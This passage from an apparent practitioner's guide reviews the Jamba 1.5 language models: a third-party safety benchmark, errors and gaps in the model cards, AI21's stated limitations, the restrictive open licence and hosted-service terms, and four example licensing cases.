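At least one firm with no stated connection to AI21 has tested both Jamba 1.5 models. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) used software from his company, Aymara, to write 250 prompts based on ten safety policies. The policies cover hate speech, misinformation and illegal activities, which the tenets also cover, and self-harm and sexual content, which have no tenet of their own. Another AI model marked each answer as safe or unsafe. Contreras discarded 24 prompts because the marking was inconsistent. A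 person checked 226 of the remaining answers and agreed with the AI model's marking on 93% of them.

The 20 models gave safe answers 73.2% of the time on average. Both Jamba models finished in the bottom seven, with averages between 59.5% and 67.4%. The best model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reached 86.2%. Contreras used the default settings and mentions no system message, so the Jamba models might have done better with AI21's system message.

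The ranking is weak evidence by itself. The differences between individual models were not statistically significant, so chance could explain the gap between Jamba and any one competitor. Contreras also counted every refusal as safe, so his test, like AI21's, doesn't penalize needless refusals. He has kept most of the prompts private to stop developers from training on them, but he published the ten policies in full, which a company could use to write its own.

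## Checking the model cards and the licence before using Jamba 1.5

Most people who download Jamba 1.5 see a model card first. Hugging Face then asks them to share their contact details and accept AI21's conditions before it releases the files. The two cards explain well how to run the models but give little help in deciding whether to use them.

### What the cards contain

The cards are nearly identical. Each begins with a sales description, in which AI21 calls the models "the most powerful & efficient long-context models on the market". The model details follow, including a knowledge cutoff of 5 March 2024 and the nine supported languages: English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Italian, Dutch, German, Arabic and Hebrew. Benchmark tables come next and include the two safety scores from the technical report.

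The table of scores by language on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, matters to anyone who plans to use the models in a language other than English. Large scores 75.8 in French and 67.1 in Arabic, and Mini scores 65.9 and 57.3. The main MMLU scores on the cards are 81.2 for Large and 69.7 for Mini, but AI21 had the models reason step by step for those and doesn't say whether it did so in the other languages. AI21 gives no score for Hebrew and no safety results by language.

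Each model card is mostly instructions. Large needs a server with eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors, even after compression. Mini needs two, or one if the user compresses it. AI21 also provides sample code for having the models use software tools and answer from documents, and for training them further.

Developers should check this code before copying it. In the tool example, a user asks about the weather in Jerusalem and London, but the model's second request to the weather service has "celsius" where the city should be. The next example shows the same request with London filled in, without explaining the change. The sample code for starting the models includes a system message that tells the model to speak like an ancient oracle, rather than the message AI21 recommends for safety. Both models did worse in AI21's own tests without the recommended message.

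The training instructions include no warning that further training can weaken a model's refusals. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, cites research in which fine-tuning removed the safety training behind such refusals. A company that follows the instructions should repeat its safety tests after training.

AI21 Labs' only statement about intended use is that the models are optimized for business uses such as calling software functions, producing structured output and basing answers on supplied documents. Neither card has a section on limitations, unsuitable uses or safety. Neither mentions the tenets, so a reader has to follow the link to the technical report to learn that they exist.

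AI21 has since renamed both repositories and edited the cards. By May 2025 AI21 had added a notice to the Mini card that the model would be deprecated on "May 6, 2024", which is before its release. The correct year is 2025. The card still listed no limitations. In March 2025, Motit's *Update README.md* added three lines to the Large card, probably the same notice. AI21's Hugging Face collection page, *Jamba-1.5*, shows that both repositories changed again on 2 February 2026, so prospective users should read the live cards.

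The card for Jamba Large 1.7, a successor from July 2025, covers intended use better, listing uses by industry that include investment research, banking chatbots, medical reports and personalized tutoring. Mistakes in these areas can be serious, but the card still has no limitations section. It also drops the two safety scores and reports only how well the model follows instructions and keeps to its source documents.

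### Where AI21 lists the limitations

AI21 did write a list of limitations. It appears in Microsoft's Azure catalog, on the page AI21 Labs' *AI21 Jamba 1.5 Mini* (2025), and in the company's own documentation, AI21 Labs' *Jamba*. The list has five points:

- Accuracy: Jamba is much more accurate on inputs that resemble its training data, and less predictable on new kinds of input.
- Consistency: answers sometimes contradict themselves or contain "seemingly random sentences and paragraphs".
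- Western and English bias: Jamba learned mainly from English text on the internet and can repeat or amplify the prejudices in it.
- Explainability: it is hard to explain or predict how Jamba will respond without further training.
- Recency: Jamba knows nothing about events after March 2024.

This is useful, but most of it would apply to any language model of the time. AI21 gives no figures, so a reader can't tell how often answers contradict themselves. AI21 also leaves out two weaknesses its own tests found. Performance falls somewhat on very long inputs, and attack prompts often get the models to break the tenets.

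People looking up the larger model may miss the list of limitations, because its Azure page, AI21 Labs' *AI21 Jamba 1.5 Large* (2025), has a heading for limitations but no list under it. The page also swaps the model's parameter counts, giving 94 billion in total and 398 billion active, though a table further down has them the right way round. Both Azure pages list only seven of the nine official languages, leaving out Italian and Dutch.

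The Azure pages also describe a content filter. Microsoft's software checks requests and answers for harmful material when people try the models through GitHub Models, and customers who deploy a model on Azure can configure the filter. The filter is part of Microsoft's service, so someone who downloads the weights from Hugging Face has to add their own.

### The licence

On both cards, AI21 calls the licence "permissive" and says that it allows "full research use and commercial use under the license terms". Programmers normally use "permissive" for licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which let anyone use the software for almost any purpose if they keep the notices. AI21 Labs' *Jamba Open Model License Agreement* (2024), dated 25 August, is much narrower because it bars some users completely and others from commercial use.

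Anyone who downloads or uses the models accepts the agreement, even without clicking a button. If they sign up with an organization's email address, the organization becomes the licensee, so an employee who downloads Jamba out of curiosity could bind their employer.

The licence's basic grant lets users copy, modify, distribute and use the models free of charge worldwide, except in countries under a US embargo. Licensees own the modified versions they make, and AI21 claims no rights in the text the models produce.

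Under the licence, a licensee may not use Jamba for any purpose "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation" if it and its affiliates together have more than 50 million US dollars in annual revenue. Revenue unrelated to Jamba counts too. AI21 gives internal operations as an example of a forbidden purpose, so a large company can't avoid the limit by using the model only internally. If it uses Jamba commercially anyway, the licence ends automatically. The agreement doesn't define "affiliate", which could matter to a company with a large investor.

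Government bodies, their agencies and "quasi-governmental" entities get no licence, whatever their revenue or purpose. They have to ask AI21 for one, and AI21 can refuse for any reason. The model cards don't mention this ban, and it is easy to miss in the licence because it is among the miscellaneous terms in the last section.

Licensees who share the models, or a product that uses them, must:

- give recipients a copy of the agreement and bind them to it
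- include AI21's copyright notice
- state how they changed the model, if they did
- begin the name of any AI model they built or improved with Jamba with the word "Jamba", as Enkrypt AI did with Jamba 1.5a.

The first condition could cause trouble for companies that sell software because, read literally, it also binds their customers to the revenue limit and the government ban. The naming rule is also awkward, because AI21 grants no trademark rights under another clause.

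#### The missing acceptable use policy

Licensees must also obey the Jamba Open Model Acceptable Use Policy, which AI21 makes part of the agreement. However, the address AI21 gives for the policy leads to the licence, which doesn't contain it, and searches turn up no separate text.

This gap is serious because, as Klyman explains, such a policy is binding, whereas a model card is not an enforceable contract. Other developers' policies are a poor guide to what this one might contain. Klyman compared 30 and found 127 different restrictions. All 30 ban illegal content, which AI21's licence already covers by requiring users to obey the law. But only nine explicitly restrict political content, eight medical advice and seven content about weapons. A company planning a medical or political use should ask AI21 for the policy in writing before it starts.

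#### Termination and liability

AI21 may end the licence if a licensee breaks any term, without giving the licensee time to fix the problem. The licence also ends automatically if the licensee sues anyone, not only AI21, claiming that Jamba or its output infringes the licensee's intellectual property. For example, a newspaper that used Jamba would lose its licence if it sued another company for publishing Jamba output copied from the newspaper's articles. After termination, the licensee must stop using the models and delete every copy, including its own modified versions.

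AI21 provides the models without any warranty and accepts no liability for damages. If a court doesn't allow it to exclude direct damages, it limits them to five dollars. Licensees must also cover AI21's losses and legal costs if their use of Jamba leads someone else to make a claim against AI21. This indemnity has no upper limit and no exception for faults in the model. For example, if a company's Jamba chatbot falsely accused someone of fraud and that person sued AI21, the company could have to pay.

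AI21 would find it hard to enforce some of these terms. Model developers can rarely see what people do with downloaded weights. Such licences also rely on copyright, and Klyman notes that it is unclear whether copyright covers models. He still expects companies to comply to avoid legal risk. A company that relies on weak enforcement also risks having to remove Jamba from a finished product.

### AI21's hosted service

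Different rules apply to customers who use Jamba through AI21's own platform (AI21 Studio) or pay AI21 to install a model privately. Their contract is AI21 Labs' *AI21 Models Terms of Service* (2024).

| | Downloaded weights | Service bought from AI21 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Only if group revenue is 50 million dollars or less | As agreed in the order |
| Publishing results of stress tests | No specific restriction | Only with AI21's written approval |
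| Copyright claims by outsiders | User covers AI21's costs | AI21 defends the customer, with exceptions |
| AI21's maximum liability | Nothing, or 5 dollars where the law requires some | Fees for the last six months, or 100 dollars if there were none |
| Governing law | California | Israel |

The service gives customers more legal protection but restricts how they use it. They may not use it to give medical or financial advice or to train other AI models. They also may not rely on its output alone for decisions that have a legal or similarly serious effect on a person. A bank could use it to summarize a loan application, but a person would have to decide whether to approve the loan.

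AI21 Labs' *Usage Guidelines* adds rules for applications built on the service:

- Nobody may use it for harassment, fraud, spam, misinformation or the promotion of self-harm.
- A person must check each text before it goes on a public site where more than 100 people may see it.
- The first person to read a text must not be led to think that a human wrote it.
- An application with more than 100 users a month must let them report harmful text.
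- Nobody may use the service to classify people by characteristics such as religion, ethnic background or political views.

These are more practical than the tenets because they specify what a business should build, such as a button for reporting harmful text. They refer only to AI21 Studio, but AI21 Labs requires Jamba users in general to follow them, in its documentation and on the Azure page for Mini. The open licence doesn't include them, and AI21 describes it as the entire agreement, so it is unclear whether they bind people who run the downloaded weights, though following them would be sensible either way.

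The guidelines for Jamba 1.5 appear in nearly the same form in a copy of AI21 Labs' *Responsible use* from 8 August 2024, two weeks before the release, so AI21 didn't write them specifically for this model. For an evaluation of bias, that page refers readers to a paper on the older Jurassic models.

The guidelines allow customers who follow the rules to run applications with live users without further approval. This conflicts with the contract, which says that if an order names no specific use, the customer may use the output only internally and non-commercially, and not in a finished product. Customers should therefore have their intended use written into the order.

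Few people can still get Jamba 1.5 under a separate agreement with AI21 Labs, so the open licence sets the terms for most new users. AI21 deprecated both models on its own service on 6 May 2025. It also sold its models under a separate agreement on Amazon's cloud service, but AWS's *Jamba 1.5 Mini* gives 26 November 2026 as the end date for Mini there.

### Four cases

A private university's lab may use Jamba for academic research, even if the university earns more than 50 million dollars, because such research isn't primarily commercial. The lab should be more careful with research that a company pays for. The university's admissions office probably couldn't use the same copy to answer emails, since AI21 treats internal operations as commercial. If the lab publishes a retrained model, it must follow the naming and notice rules. A public university should ask AI21 first, because it may count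 as a government body.

**A startup with 10 million dollars in revenue** may build Jamba into a product and sell it, provided that it has no affiliates whose revenue takes the total over the 50 million limit. Its main problem is that the terms it has to pass on to customers seem to forbid a large bank or a government ministry from using the product. It should settle this with AI21 before signing a contract with such a customer. It also needs a plan for replacing Jamba or buying a licence if its revenue approaches the limit.

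A firm whose group earns 60 million dollars may not use Jamba commercially, even if the firm's own share of that revenue is only 5 million. Using Jamba to summarize its own contracts would break the licence, and so would selling a chatbot built on it. Testing Jamba before a purchase is arguably commercial too, so the firm should get written permission even for a trial.

A city council has no licence to use Jamba 1.5 for any purpose, including research, and clicking "accept" on Hugging Face doesn't change that. Hiring a contractor to run Jamba may not help, because the contractor would have to bind the council to an agreement that gives the council no rights.

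The firm and the council could ask AI21 for a separate licence or consider a newer model. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) lists Jamba2 Mini under Apache 2.0, which has no revenue limit and no ban on government use. They would need to test that model themselves, because AI21's scores for Jamba 1.5 don't apply to it.
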